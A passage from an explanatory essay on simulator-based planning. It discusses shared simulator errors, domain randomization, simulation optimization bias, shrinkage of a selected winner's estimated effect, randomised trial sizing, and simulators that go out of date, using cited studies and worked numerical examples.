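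If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the new score averages 3.26, so half the overstatement remains. If the errors are identical, it averages 4.35 again, and the simulators' agreement is no evidence that the score is accurate. Simulators often share errors because they share data or assumptions. In the health-campaign study, a different kind of model trained on the same records also predicted a jump to 63% without the campaign.

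Averaging several simulators leaves their shared errors in place. *Wrong Together* (2026) averages several simulators of survey respondents, estimates their shared error in countries where answers from real people are also available, and uses that estimate to correct the results for other countries. The correction works only to the extent that the error is similar across countries.

*From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) used a learned model to find treatments for simulated casualties, then tested six that had succeeded in the model by replaying them in Pulse, a separate simulator of human physiology. Five also succeeded there. One casualty, who had bled to death after 45 minutes without treatment, survived for at least 75 minutes in Pulse with the proposed treatment. The sixth treatment failed in Pulse, which more rollouts of the learned model would not have revealed. The paper presents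 the result as a proof of concept, not as evidence about real patients.

A simulator can also leave out something real without harming the choice. In *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose between two ways of limiting a simulated market crash. It could first experiment in a laboratory version of the market, and its choice was then tested on different seeds. Across 24 markets, access to a laboratory cut one model's average regret from 8.9 to 3.8. One laboratory left out how traders change strategies during the crash, which the test market included. Adding this to the laboratory gave no clear further benefit.

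### Varying the uncertain inputs

A planner who doesn't know how many drivers will obey a speed limit can draw a different compliance rate for each rollout. Roboticists call this *domain randomization*. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reviews its use in closing the "reality gap" between simulated and real robots. A controller that works across many values of friction and weight is more likely to work on a real robot than one tuned to a single value of each.

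Sampling the simulator's settings adds a new source of luck, so a controller tuned on a limited number of them looks better on those settings than it is on average over all possible settings. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this *simulation optimization bias* and proves it with Jensen's inequality, which is also used to prove the winner's curse. The paper also estimates how far a controller is from the best one by comparing it with the best controller for the sampled settings. This estimate tends to overstate the gap, as does the one Mak and colleagues use for stochastic programs.

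Scoring the chosen option on newly drawn settings removes this bias, but only within the range the planner sampled. If every sampled compliance rate is too high, or the simulator leaves out side streets that drivers would use to avoid the limit, scores from fresh draws will have the same error.

Varying the inputs also doesn't correct for having picked the winner. Suppose the planner knows that the simulator's fixed errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and draws many possible effects for each option around its simulated effect. The winner's draws average 4.35 again, so it appears to have a 75% chance of being worth more than the 3 points it costs. But an option that wins with a simulated effect of 4.35 has probably benefited from a fixed error. Shrinkage, using the variance of the fixed errors in place of the variance of luck, gives an expected effect of 2.18 and a 28% chance of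 covering the cost.

The planner can measure the fixed errors only by comparing the simulator with reality. *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (2024) models the gap between simulated and real performance as a random function of the robot's settings. Similar settings tend to have similar gaps, so a few real runs also help correct the simulated results for settings not yet tried on the robot. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) instead uses real results to adjust the range of values that the simulator samples.

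### Trying the winner for real

A randomised trial of the winner against the baseline measures the winner's real effect directly. The estimate is unbiased because, like a score on fresh seeds, it comes from data that were not used to choose the winner.

The planner should not use the simulated effect to choose the trial's size. Suppose individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points, as the rollouts do. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.35 points at the 5% significance level, the trial needs about 330 people in each group. If the real effect is 2.18 points, that trial has only a 29% chance of detecting it, and the planner may wrongly abandon a useful option. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 1,320 people in each group.

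The trial provides no information about the nine options the simulator rejected. In the running example, the truly best option is worth 0.90 points more than the winner on average. A planner can put the top three options in the trial instead of one, but must then correct the best result for selection again. Some options, such as closing every school in a country, are hard to randomise.

Results also go out of date when the world changes. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a company that sets its policy with a simulator fitted to past data. Updating the simulator with new data from the current policy may not help. For example, if a shop always places the same order and sells out every week, its records don't show whether a larger order would also have sold.

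The company can find out by trying other orders, but some of them will lose money. Parikh and colleagues compared several approaches in simulated vending machines. When unsold stock was cheap, no approach beat the original policy by more than a few percent. When unsold stock was expensive and demand had changed at many machines, randomised experiments on a sample of the machines did best in most scenarios. When demand had changed at only a few machines in ways the sales records didn't show, updating the simulator from those records did best.
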